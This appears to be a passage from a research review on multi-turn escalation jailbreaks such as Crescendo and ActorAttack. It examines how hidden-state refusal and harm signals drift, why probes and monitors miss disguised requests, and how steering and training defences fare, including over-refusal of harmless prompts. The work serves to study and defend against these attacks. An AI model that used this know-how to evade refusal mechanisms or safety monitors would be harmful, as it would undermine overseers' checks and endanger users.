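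Detection also depends on the choice of harmful examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts in MTK's reference bank with prompts that resembled the attack family it had been missing. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of the target family from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

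None of these twelve families is an escalation attack, but the result is relevant to Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe, which was trained on single-turn requests and answers. If the harmful training examples also included escalation attacks, the probe might classify the same replies as harmful. The original finding would still hold, because it concerns whether a reply resembles the material that single-turn defences learn to block. A probe trained on conversations would instead test whether the model's hidden states distinguish the reply from benign ones at all.

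Comparing attacks with benign conversations of the same length comes closer to answering the second question, but it requires a separate threshold for each stage of the conversation. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two groups perfectly at turn 5, but at turn 1 it would miss one attack in three and flag one benign conversation in three.

### A fixed direction or a new one

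The answer also depends on whether researchers keep one direction throughout or compute a new one from the conversations. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the first is its position along a harmfulness direction found with single prompts. At the last turn, attacks average (0.5, 3) and benign conversations average (0.5, 1). Both groups average 0.5 along the old direction, so they look the same. A new direction computed from the difference in means, (0, 2), separates them, with attacks averaging 3 and benign conversations averaging 1. The groups do differ, but the second number could represent the subject or the user's style instead of harm.

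There is good evidence that single-prompt jailbreaks often differ from benign prompts in ways that an existing probe can't detect. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes for three models on plain harmful and benign prompts. Each probe takes the hidden state at the last token and first reduces it to 64 numbers, which means it can only respond to changes along 64 directions. Doda took the average difference d between benign prompts and the jailbreaks that the probe had missed, and calculated how much of it lay within those directions:

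E = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²,

where Πd is the part of d that the probe can read. If d is (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number, E is 9/25, or 36%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, E was 3.5% for the missed jailbreaks and 9.0% for plain harmful prompts. A random direction would score about 1.6%, since the probe uses 64 of the 4,096 dimensions. So the missed jailbreaks had moved away from the benign prompts, but almost entirely in directions the probe doesn't use.

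A larger probe did not solve the problem. Increasing the probe from 64 numbers to 1,024 raised jailbreak detection from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed it in Mistral and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. The training data is a more likely cause than the probe's size, because the plain prompts used for training contain no examples of jailbreaks.

In escalation attacks, Husieva and Alvarez got the highest AUROC with the direction computed from final turns, which worked consistently across layers. The directions computed from single goals varied more and did worse in the early layers. One would expect this if the final-turn direction combines a general harm signal with features specific to the attacks.

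A new direction isn't always better, though. When Sheta and colleagues built a reference for their gradient detector from multi-turn attacks, the detector's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.78 with the original single-prompt reference. They tested this on only 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations, too few to tell which reference is better.

### The last token can miss what earlier tokens show

Most readings of a request come from one token at or near its end. Doda tested how much a single-token reading misses by running the probes on the same harmful requests, both stated plainly and placed inside jailbreak prompts. Doda also ran the probes on harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time at an airport.

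| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests detected | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Requests inside jailbreaks detected | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless questions flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda then ran the same probes on every token of the jailbreaks the probes had missed. In 279 of the 696 misses across the three models, the jailbreak had left the wording of the original request intact, so the request could still be located in the text. The probe scored the request as harmful in all 279, even though it had scored the last token as safe.

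On its own, a high score at an earlier token is almost no evidence that the harm signal was present and then faded by the end. When Doda took the highest score anywhere in each prompt, the probes flagged every jailbreak, but they also flagged every harmless XSTest question. For Llama, the harmless questions' highest scores averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the last token.

The sequence of hidden states was more informative. Doda fitted one statistical model to the token sequences of plain harmful prompts and another to those of benign prompts, then scored each new sequence z of T tokens by which model fitted it better:

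s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z) − log p_benign(z)].

Dividing by T keeps length alone from giving a prompt an extreme score. This method caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks the last-token probes missed and flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions. So a prompt can look harmful as a whole even when its last token does not.

All of these were single prompts, and each jailbreak contained a harmful request. In a successful Crescendo attack, the user may never state the goal, so there may be no earlier token that reveals it.

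### Replies that move in opposite directions

Measurements during the reply are harder to reconcile. In *TrajGuard*, the hidden states for jailbreaks often overlap with benign ones at the end of the prompt, then move towards the harmful region as the model writes. He, Wang and colleagues report nearly the opposite in *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), where the hidden states in their examples stay in the "safe" region or move into it during the reply.

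The *TrajGuard* regions come from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, without any replies. The researchers measure the distance from a hidden state to the center of each region, adjusted for how widely that region spreads:

score = d_benign − d_harmful.

In one dimension, suppose the benign center is at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful center is at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A state at 2 is equally far from both centers, but it is two standard deviations from the benign center and only one from the harmful center. Squaring these gives 4 and 1, so the score is 4 − 1 = 3 and the state counts as closer to the harmful region.

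The detector usually intervened between 18 and 33 tokens into the reply. Some of that delay comes from smoothing the scores with a running average. Each new score makes up only a fifth of the average, so the average would take about eleven tokens to reflect 90% of a sudden jump.

Crossing into the harmful region can also be a false alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that it should flag at most 0.5% of benign replies. But in a test on Vicuna-7B with other harmless prompts, many chosen to sound dangerous, the geometric score alone flagged 18.4%. The full system avoids most of these false alarms because it stops a reply only after a language model has checked the text.

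He et al. trained probes on the last token of safe and harmful prompts, then used them to score seven types of single-turn jailbreak on five models. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classed most types as safe in roughly the first ten layers. These early readings are the least reliable, because the probes only approached 99% accuracy at around the tenth layer. In the last ten layers, three types still looked safe, while others, including AutoDAN and PAIR, looked harmful through the final layer. Some of these harmful-looking attacks succeeded anyway, so a jailbreak can work even if its prompt doesn't land in the safe region.

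To check what the probes had learned, He and colleagues translated each probe's direction into the words it makes more likely. For two of the three kinds of probe, the "safe" end corresponded to words such as "Sure" and "certain", and the "harmful" end to "cannot" and "Sorry". They take this as confirmation that the directions represent safety, but a simpler reading is that they represent agreeing and refusing. If so, the movement of successful jailbreaks towards the safe end shows little more than that the model is about to comply. The third kind, the linear probe, produced mostly unrelated words, so it doesn't show which reading is correct.

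This would also explain why the two sets of results point in opposite directions. A model writing a harmful answer is both agreeing to the request and producing harmful content. One set of probes may mainly detect the agreement, and the other the harmful content.

The contrast is clearest for DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request inside a story, because both groups tested it on Llama-2-7B. In the example He and colleagues show, the hidden states look like those for a safe prompt throughout. *TrajGuard* took longer to catch this attack than any other, about 86 tokens on average, but it cut the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 62% to 6%. Most of the replies must therefore have crossed into *TrajGuard*'s harmful region.

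*TrajGuard* is the only one of these three token-position studies to include an escalation attack. In that study, ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79% to 9%, which again suggests that most of the replies eventually registered as harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the opposite for Crescendo replies. The two studies used different attacks and reference sets, with one fitting its regions to instructions and the other training its probe on replies. *TrajGuard* doesn't report readings for each turn of ActorAttack, so it can't show whether the user's last request looked benign.

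### What earlier turns change

*ALTSTEER* provides the mildest test of conversational context, and it measures refusal rather than harm. Its refusal direction is the difference between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, so harmful content should largely cancel out. The score is the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden state at the last token, averaged over all layers. The safety mechanism switches on when the score is above zero.

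The small fall after one benign exchange, from 93.0% to 89.5%, amounts to seven of the 200 requests. Six of them came from one of the two collections, where the rate fell from 94% to 88%. In the other collection, it fell from 92% to 91%.

The shift in the score was probably small. In a larger test without the extra exchange, about 9% of harmful prompts scored between 0 and 0.1. If the extra exchange typically lowered scores by 0.1, the mechanism should have missed about 9% more requests, but it missed only 3.5% more. The comparison is rough because the larger test used a different mix of prompts. The experiment is also weak evidence about benign-looking final requests, because its last message stated the harmful goal outright.

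Longer context had conflicting effects in two studies of Llama-3.1-8B. For Husieva and Alvarez, including the full conversation generally gave the highest AUROC. Sheta and colleagues found that adding earlier messages made the attacks written by people harder to detect:

| User messages scored together | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| All | 0.74 |

The gap was larger in conversations with at least seven user messages, where scoring messages individually gave an AUROC of 0.86 and scoring them all together gave 0.74. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few that are close to the goal. But on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring all the messages together worked best, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.56 for single messages, so dilution may not happen in every model.

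Sheta and colleagues remove the model's replies, while Husieva and Alvarez keep them. If much of the harm signal comes from those replies, more history would help only when it includes them. Researchers could test this by running Husieva and Alvarez's method with the replies masked.

Successful Crescendo attacks scored lower than ordinary chats in the gradient study, but conversation length may account for some of this. Each conversation's score is the highest of its individual scores, so longer conversations have more chances to score high. The attacks averaged 3.1 user messages, while the researchers matched the benign chats to the longer human-written attacks. If every message's score came at random from the same distribution, a three-message attack would outscore a seven-message chat only three times in ten. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was also low, at 0.32,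 when the researchers scored all the user messages together and took no maximum.

Compressing the history into a single message also gave conflicting results. It hardly changed the readings of Bullwinkel and colleagues but usually lowered the AUROC that Husieva and Alvarez measured. Their different metrics are enough to explain this. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted the reply tokens on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, and that count stays the same when states move without crossing the boundary. AUROC depends on how the scores of attacks rank against those of benign conversations, so it can fall when only the benign scores change.

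In the invented example, suppose compression leaves the turn 5 attack scores at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 but raises the benign scores to 0.9, 1.3 and 1.5. No attack is above the threshold of 2 before or after compression, but the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.67 because the attack now scores higher in only six of the nine attack-benign pairs.

The position of the tokens probably matters too. By the middle of a long reply, the model can draw on many reply tokens, which have the same wording in both formats. The last token of the request, however, comes directly after the text that the researchers rearranged. Without the turn markers, the model has to infer who said what from the text alone, which could blur the difference between attacks and ordinary conversations.

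### The measurement that would decide it

To settle whether the final request looks benign, researchers need to compare it with two things at the same depth of conversation: an ordinary message and a direct harmful request. They would use one fixed direction, computed without any attack conversations, and measure all three at the last token of the user's message. Let a_t be the average projection for attacks at turn t, b_t the average for benign conversations and d_t the average for direct requests made after t − 1 harmless turns. Then

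q_t = (a_t − b_t) / (d_t − b_t)

places the attack on a scale where 0 means that it looks like an ordinary message and 1 means that it looks as harmful as asking outright.

If direct requests score 2.5 at both turns of the invented example, q is 0.02 at turn 1 and 0.5 at turn 5. The final request would then be halfway between benign and openly harmful requests, which neither a threshold nor an AUROC would show.

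If q stayed near 0 at the last turn of successful attacks, the model would be representing the request as benign, whereas a q near 1 would mean that the harm signal was intact and that something else made the model comply. Some of the benign conversations should move step by step towards a specific, harmless goal, so that a high q could not be due to the step-by-step style of an attack alone. Researchers should also repeat the measurement on the first tokens of each reply, with only the earlier turns in context, to test whether a request that looks harmful can lead to a reply that looks benign.

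Much of the data already exists. Husieva and Alvarez could calculate a first version of q from their conversations and depth-matched control direction by reporting the average projections alongside the AUROCs.

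## Does the drift cause compliance?

Even an exact measurement of how harmful the final request looks to the model would not show that this reading affects the answer. The usual account of escalation attacks combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- The history changes the model's behavior. Researchers can show this by keeping the last message fixed, changing what comes before it and counting how often the model complies.
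- The history changes the hidden state. Researchers can show this by changing the history and measuring the hidden states for text that stays the same.
- The change in the hidden state produces the change in behavior. To show this, researchers have to leave the text alone and change the hidden state itself, during a multi-turn conversation.

Changes in a model's hidden states cause compliance in a trivial sense, because the model computes every word of its reply from those states. It is uncertain whether the particular change that researchers measure, such as a fall along the refusal direction, causes the model to comply. A conversation changes thousands of numbers in the hidden states at once, so some other change could be responsible while the projection onto the refusal direction falls at the same time.

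There is already good evidence that conversation history changes the hidden state. For example, when Bullwinkel and colleagues masked the model's earlier replies, the reading for an identical final reply changed in some conversations.

### Changing the history before a fixed message

Li and colleagues tested the effect on behavior by editing the history of their own attack conversations while keeping the final query unchanged. They shuffled the earlier exchanges, cut each one to its first 30% or 50%, or kept only the last one or two. They also inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history, or replaced the first exchange with one.

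Shuffling or shortening the conversation history lowered compliance. Inserting a refusal also lowered it, most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening.

Li and colleagues conclude from the shuffling test that the order of the conversation matters, not just its content. But shuffling also makes a conversation less coherent and usually changes which exchange comes just before the final query. With four exchanges, a random order leaves the last one in place only a quarter of the time. Shuffling all but the last exchange would be a better test of order. Li and colleagues also didn't measure how much compliance falls after a neutral edit, such as a paraphrase.

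Oddly, keeping the last two exchanges gave lower compliance than keeping only the last one. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation acts as noise once the opening is gone. That may be right, but it fits poorly with their idea that each turn adds evidence for complying.

A separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct removed the history, so that the attack became a series of unconnected single prompts. This lowered the success rate by 25.5 percentage points, more than removing any other part of the attack that was tested. Even so, the attack succeeded on almost 70% of the benchmark's requests without the history, compared with 94% for the full attack. Removing the role lowered the success rate by 17.8 points and removing the softer rewording lowered it by 11.6, which fits the large drop in the refusal signal at the first turn.

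### Organization or length

A carefully organized attack also tends to be a longer one. In the *SoK* survey, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tried to separate the two. They compared a direct request with two kinds of conversation of similar length. In one, the attacker repeated the request with small changes after each refusal. In the other, the attacker began with safe, related topics and escalated. The attack success rates were:

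| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request added only 2 to 6 points, while escalation added 39 to 62. But repeating a request after each refusal presumably fills the history with refusals, and the history tests suggest these make later compliance less likely. Part of the gap may therefore come from what the model had already said rather than how the attacker organized the questions.

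The survey's other comparison used questions labeled by how malicious they were, with the same number of turns in each condition. Averaged over seven models, the success rate was 89% when the questions ran from least to most malicious, 60% when they were in random order and 77% when they were all mild.

The averages hide large differences between models. Mild questions worked exactly as well as rising ones on both Vicuna models, and random order worked exactly as well as rising order on Mistral. Rising order beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3, where it succeeded 82% of the time and the alternatives 46% and 48%. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test requests per condition. If so, the 8-point lead of rising order over mild questions on ChatGLM is a difference of four requests.

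The survey's formal finding is only that organization seems to contribute something beyond the amount of context, which is a weaker claim than the one in its abstract. The Vicuna results make the weaker claim easier to defend.

The way a conversation escalates can still greatly affect whether the model complies with the final request. In another test, the researchers fixed the number of steps and the final level of malice, and varied only how the increase was spread over the steps. The final success rate on Llama-3 ranged from 20% to 96%.

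So conversation history clearly affects behavior, though how much depends on the model. None of these experiments intervened directly on the hidden state. Li and colleagues measured refusal projections elsewhere in their paper but don't report them for the edited histories, so it isn't clear whether the edits that lowered compliance also restored the refusal signal.

### What single-turn steering can show

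Steering means adding or removing a direction while a model runs, as Arditi and colleagues did. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), removing the refusal direction from Qwen3-14B raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. Zhao and colleagues had also made models refuse harmless instructions, by adding the harmfulness direction.

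These experiments show that the directions can control refusal, but not that an escalation attack works by changing them. The researchers choose how strongly to steer the model, and an attack may lower the signal by much less or work through something else. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found several independent refusal directions, and warns that successful steering with one vector does not prove that a single direction reliably controls refusal.

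Copying the internal state from one run to another comes closer to testing how an attack works. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) did this for single-turn attacks that append a string of characters to a request. The researchers matched 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction. They then took the attention output at the template tokens just before the reply in each successful run and copied it into the matching failed run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their text was unchanged.

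Researchers could also copy the model's internal states between two conversations that end in the same message, one leading to refusal and the other to compliance. This would show that the difference lies in the copied states, but not which part of them matters, because copying transfers everything at once.

### When the model's own text carries the decision

A conversation also contains text that the model has already written, and that text stays in place when researchers change a hidden state. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied a similar problem in a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful instructions, all of which it normally refused. They then steered it away from refusal and varied what happened to the written reasoning:

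| Steering during the answer | Written reasoning | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

(The steering direction in the table comes from the end of the instruction. A direction from the end of the reasoning raised compliance to 43% with the original reasoning in place.)

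The model usually still refused under steering when it was given the original reasoning. It nearly always complied, much as Qwen3-14B did, when it could rewrite the reasoning under steering. The last row is the most relevant to conversations. In that test, the researchers no longer changed the hidden states directly, but text written under the earlier steering was enough to make the model comply almost half the time.

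The model's earlier replies could have the same effect in an escalation attack. If they do, a projection at the last turn would leave out some of what determines the answer, and two conversations with the same projection could end differently. But this is only an analogy. Yang and colleagues tested single prompts on one model and didn't establish which parts of the reasoning mattered. Removing the reasoning also puts the model in an unusual situation, which may partly explain the 70%.

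### Steering during a live attack

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Constitutional adapters*, where they used the refusal direction as a baseline for a new defence. They added the direction to the hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B at every token while another model carried out Crescendo and ActorAttack. Crescendo's success rate fell from 99.2% to 90.9%, and ActorAttack's from 95.0% to 88.1%.

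The same steering reduced the success rates of four single-turn jailbreaks by 61% to 82% in relative terms, but reduced those of the two escalation attacks by only 7% to 8%. The refusal signal may matter much less in conversations, but the difference could have other explanations.

Lowet and Kurzeja's intervention was fairly small. They added only 0.3 times the refusal vector, which moves the model's state by less than a third of the distance between the average harmful and harmless states at that layer. They chose this strength because larger ones made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They didn't measure how far the projection had fallen at each turn.

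Another is that the attacker could keep trying. Crescendo had up to 20 queries for each goal. Suppose each query succeeds 25% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.75²⁰ = 99.7%.

If steering halves the chance per query to 12.5%, the total is still

1 − 0.875²⁰ = 93.1%.

Steering that halves the success rate of each attempt would then lower the overall success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Real attempts aren't independent, but the overall rate can still fall less than the per-attempt rate whenever an attacker adapts and retries.

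The ActorAttack result may have little to do with refusal. As controls, Lowet and Kurzeja trained small modifications to the model on documents about careful work, with no content about values. These lowered ActorAttack's success by 3 to 9 points, about as much as the refusal direction did. They lowered Crescendo's success by at most 2 points, so the 8-point drop with the refusal direction is more likely to be a real effect of that direction.

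Their own defence suggests that the refusal direction isn't the only part of the hidden state that affects compliance. One version uses steering vectors trained on documents about an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution for Claude, with the effect of control documents subtracted. These vectors are nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, yet in three training runs they lowered ActorAttack's success rate by 28, 51 and 53 points, and Crescendo's by 4, 14 and 28.

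The two runs that lowered it most also made the model refuse many more harmless questions. The remaining run caused about as many of these refusals as the refusal direction did. It worked much better than the refusal direction against ActorAttack but worse against Crescendo. The comparison is uneven because these vectors act at all 32 layers, while the refusal direction acts at only one.

### Restoring the signal at the last turn

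No study of escalation attacks appears to have put the lost signal back and checked whether the model refuses again. The experiment would go like this:

1. Take finished attack conversations and keep everything up to the end of the last user message fixed, so that the attacker can't adapt. Sample several replies to each and record how often the model refuses.
2. Compute a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction from single prompts, without using any attacks. Measure both projections at the first turn and at the last.
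3. At the last turn, set one projection back to its first-turn value and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Read and change refusal at the markers before the reply, and harmfulness at the last token of the user's message.
4. Let the model write its reply, and count refusals, harmful answers and unusable text separately.
5. Repeat the test with a random direction of equal size, and on benign conversations of the same length.

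If p* is the projection to restore, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + (p* − h · r̂) r̂.

With r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), a state of (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1.0. To raise the projection to 4.0, the formula adds 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (2.8, 2.9) and changes only the state's position along r̂.

The technique seems practical. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that methods that account for the current projection restored honest behavior in two larger models under malicious system prompts. These methods also avoided a build-up of repetition over several turns. However, the paper concerns dishonesty and dismissiveness, not refusal.

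The first-turn value may be the wrong target, because nearly all of the fall in the refusal projection in Li and colleagues' conversations had already happened by turn 1. Restoring the turn 1 value at turn 3 would undo only about 6% of the fall, so researchers would learn very little if the model still complied. They should therefore also restore the value for a direct request, ideally one made after the same number of harmless turns. This would test whether the whole reduction matters, rather than only the drift during the conversation.

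The random direction serves as a control because any large disturbance might change the answer. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used this control on single prompts and found that removing a random direction had far less effect than removing the refusal direction. But a random direction may be too weak a control. In Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states at the marker before the reply vary in only about ten effective dimensions, so a direction drawn from all 4,096 will mostly lie outside them. The difference between hidden states for two harmless topics, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter control.

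Suppose the model refuses 10% of the final requests in the attacks and 90% of direct ones. With the projection restored it refuses 70%, and with the control direction 14%. Then

(70 − 14) / (90 − 10) = 0.7,

so restoring the signal recovers about 70% of the lost refusals.

The benign conversations help to interpret that figure. The model should still answer them when researchers restore each one's first-turn values. Researchers should also apply a push of the same size as in the attacks, since benign conversations can have low refusal readings too. If the model refused the benign conversations just as often, the experiment would mostly repeat what single-turn steering has already shown. Smaller pushes would be more informative, because at some strength the model may refuse the attacks again but still answer the harmless requests.

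Someone also has to read the replies. Bosco and Srinivasan found that steering the model too strongly produces degenerate text, which could be miscounted as a successful defence. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a steering direction made GPT-OSS refuse 53% of jailbreaks, but the results for harmless prompts did not hold up when the researchers inspected them.

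A reverse version would test whether the fall in the signal is enough to cause compliance. Researchers would take a direct request that the model refuses even when it follows several harmless turns, and lower the projection to the value seen in successful attacks. If the model still refused, a fall of that size could not explain the attacks on its own. Continued refusal seems quite possible, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that models sometimes kept refusing under role-play after the signal had fallen by about 70%.

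Yang and colleagues' results are a reason to run the main experiment in two ways. In the first, researchers restore the projection only at the last turn and keep the model's earlier replies. In the second, they restore it at every turn and let the model rewrite its replies, while the user's messages stay the same. Lu and colleagues used the second kind of replay when they capped persona drift. If the model refused only in the second version, the signal would matter mainly through its effect on the earlier replies, and correcting it at the last turn would be too late.

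## How drift differs between models that resist and models that yield

If a shift in the hidden state makes models comply, the hidden states of models that resist escalation attacks should shift less, later, or in a different direction. Plenty of evidence shows how often particular models yield, but much less shows what happens inside the models that resist.

### Crescendo with and without circuit breakers

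The closest comparison involves two versions of the same model. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks with ten harmful goals against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and against the version hardened with circuit breakers. In each attempt the attacker had up to ten turns, and could take back a turn and try again up to ten times. These are the success rates for the five goals they later studied in depth, and for all ten together:

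| Goal | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapon | 55.6% | 7.1% |
| Post promoting self-harm | 68.8% | 38.5% |
| Illegal drug | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| Phishing email | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Firearm modification | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| All ten goals | 64.2% | 54.2% |

In Zou and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unseen single-turn attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, a relative reduction of about 90%. For Crescendo, the relative reduction was only about 16%. The tests used different attacks and judges, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

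The results for single goals are much less certain. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 attacks per goal and model, but 20 trials can't produce success rates of 55.6% or 7.1%, so the reported rates must exclude some trials. With 20 trials or fewer, 7.1% has to be 1 success in 14, and 52.9% has to be 9 in 17.

The firearm result is then 9 successes in 17 against either 10 in 16 or 5 in 8, which is no evidence that circuit breakers made the model weaker. The incendiary-weapon result is stronger evidence, because if it was 10 in 18 against 1 in 14, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But with ten goals, the chance that at least one would show such a gap is about 7%.

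On the incendiary-weapon goal, the hardened model apparently resisted 13 of 14 automated attacks and then yielded to a manual one. The researchers did not analyze the hidden states from the 13 failed attacks, which would be useful to compare with those from the successful conversation.

### Delay within a single reply

*TrajGuard* compares models' internal states more directly, although it covers drift within one reply and not across turns. It defines drift latency as the number of tokens a model writes before its hidden states cross a threshold into the harmful region. Latency was more than 37 tokens for Llama-2-7B and almost zero for Vicuna-7B. This difference probably reflects fine-tuning more than architecture, since Vicuna is itself a fine-tuned Llama model.

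The researchers fit the regions and the threshold separately for each model, which makes latencies easier to compare across models than raw projections. They suggest that latency depends on how robust the model is, but they plot only three models, which is too few to test this.

The curves also average over many replies, which can hide early crossings. Suppose the threshold is 6, and the score jumps from 0 to 10 at token 10 in half of the replies and at token 60 in the other half. The average stays at 5 between those two jumps, so the model appears to resist until token 60 even though half of its replies crossed the threshold at token 10.

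Llama-2-7B did not resist these jailbreaks, since each is paired with the harmful reply it produced. The model may have started with a longer preamble. A long latency gives a monitor more time to stop the reply, but it doesn't show that the model was closer to refusing.

### Moving harmful states away from safe ones

Researchers can also train a model to resist and see what changes inside it. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added harmful answers obtained through multi-turn attacks to the training data for circuit breakers. The defence then worked much better against such attacks, but the model also began to refuse many safe questions on sensitive subjects, such as how a drug harms the body. The hidden states for these questions lay close to those for harmful content, so the training disrupted both.

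Their method keeps the two losses that circuit breakers use and adds a third:

L = ReLU(cos(r_new, b_orig)).

Here r_new is the retrained model's hidden state for a refusal of a harmful request, and b_orig is the original model's hidden state for a safe but sensitive question with a helpful answer. Training pushes the two apart until they are at right angles. The loss acts on refusals because the rest of the training tends to move the hidden states of harmful content towards those of refusals. If the states for safe answers are far from those for refusals, the model should still answer safe questions helpfully.

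The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show what each addition contributed. The last column is an average over four tests of whether a model refuses safe prompts:

| Training | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 34% | 9.4% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 36.5% | 18% | 17.1% |
| Multi-turn attack data added | 16.5% | 10% | 34.8% |
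| Safe but sensitive examples added | 15.0% | 10% | 19.8% |
| Third loss added (X-Boundary) | 16.5% | 10% | 14.8% |

About three quarters of the reduction in needless refusals came from the extra examples and the rest from the new loss. The remaining problem varies by test. Refusals rose from 6.8% in the untrained model to 8.4% on XSTest, but from 13.7% to 28.7% on PHTest.

The multi-turn data came from ActorAttack, so Crescendo is the fairer test of whether the training generalizes. All the Crescendo rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts and a fall from 17 successes to 5. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by about as much, from 36% to 12%, with almost no increase in refusals on XSTest.

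Even the circuit breakers trained only on single-turn data nearly halved Crescendo's success rate here, whereas they barely reduced it in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different attackers and judges, and Crescendo's success rate before circuit-breaker training also differed (34% versus 64.2%). A model's measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker and the number of attempts allowed.

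Lu, Liu and colleagues measured angles between average hidden states. After the full training, the states for safe but sensitive answers stayed closer to their original direction and lay at a wider angle from those for refusals. They did not measure anything turn by turn, so the trained model might stop drifting during an attack, or it might drift just as far but have a better-placed boundary.

### Pulling disguised requests back to plain ones

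Activation consistency training targets the drift itself. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026), took pairs of prompts in which one states a harmful request plainly and the other disguises it as a jailbreak. The wording is different, but both prompts end with the same few template tokens just before the reply, usually about six. At those tokens the researchers minimized

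L = Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_orig(plain)‖²,

where the sum runs over all layers and all the shared tokens. If the original model's state for the plain request is (3, 4) and the state for the disguised one is (1, 1), the loss is 2² + 3² = 13, and training pulls the second state towards the first. Circuit breakers push harmful states somewhere new. This method instead returns a disguised request to the place where the model already represents the plain one, and where it usually refuses. A matching loss on ordinary prompts keeps the model's handling of them from changing.

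Defensive training reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks on five reasoning models, with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, from between 12% and 74% to between 0% and 11%. Separate attacking models, each trained against one defended model, succeeded on 88% to 100% of the test behaviors with the undefended models, but on none with the defended Qwen3-8B and 33% with the defended Gemma 4 model. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3 to 8 points.

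The researchers then averaged the change that training had made to the hidden states and used it as a steering direction. In Qwen3-8B, adding it at a strength of 10 made the undefended model refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting it from the trained model cut refusals to 1%. Adding it at that strength also made the undefended model refuse 21% of harmless prompts. Halving the strength eliminated those refusals, but the model then refused only 61% of the jailbreaks. The other four models gave weaker or less selective results. The researchers don't report how often the trained models themselves refuse harmless prompts, so it is unknown how much the defence increases such refusals.

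Yang and colleagues found that when a model reasons before answering, its refusal depends partly on that written reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced the trained models' reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply, and every trained model still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks. Training at the template tokens seems to make refusal depend much less on the text that follows them.

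All of these attacks were single prompts. The attacking model was given its earlier failures and could try again, but each attempt started a new conversation. Applying the method to multi-turn conversations would be straightforward, because the last turn of an escalation attack ends in the same template tokens as a direct request for the same thing. It is less clear whether it would work, because in a long conversation those tokens also need to carry information about the earlier turns, and the training might erase some of it.

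### Training on word choice alone

A model can also become more resistant without anyone acting on its hidden states. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained models on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a harmful one, and no conversations at all. (The name stands for Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure, and the paper dates from October.)

For the safe replies, the method gives more weight to the tokens that lead to a refusal. To find them, the researchers use a copy of the model from which someone has removed the refusal direction. For each token j they compute how much more likely the normal model is to write it than this copy is, as a difference in log probabilities, r_j. Each token also gets credit for what comes after it:

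G_j = r_j + λ G_{j+1}.

Suppose a reply begins "I cannot help", where r is 0.1, 2.0 and 0.4 for the three words and λ is 0.5. Working back from the last word, we get a G of 0.4 for "help", 2.2 for "cannot" and 1.2 for "I". The two models hardly differ on "I", but it receives substantial weight because it leads to "cannot".

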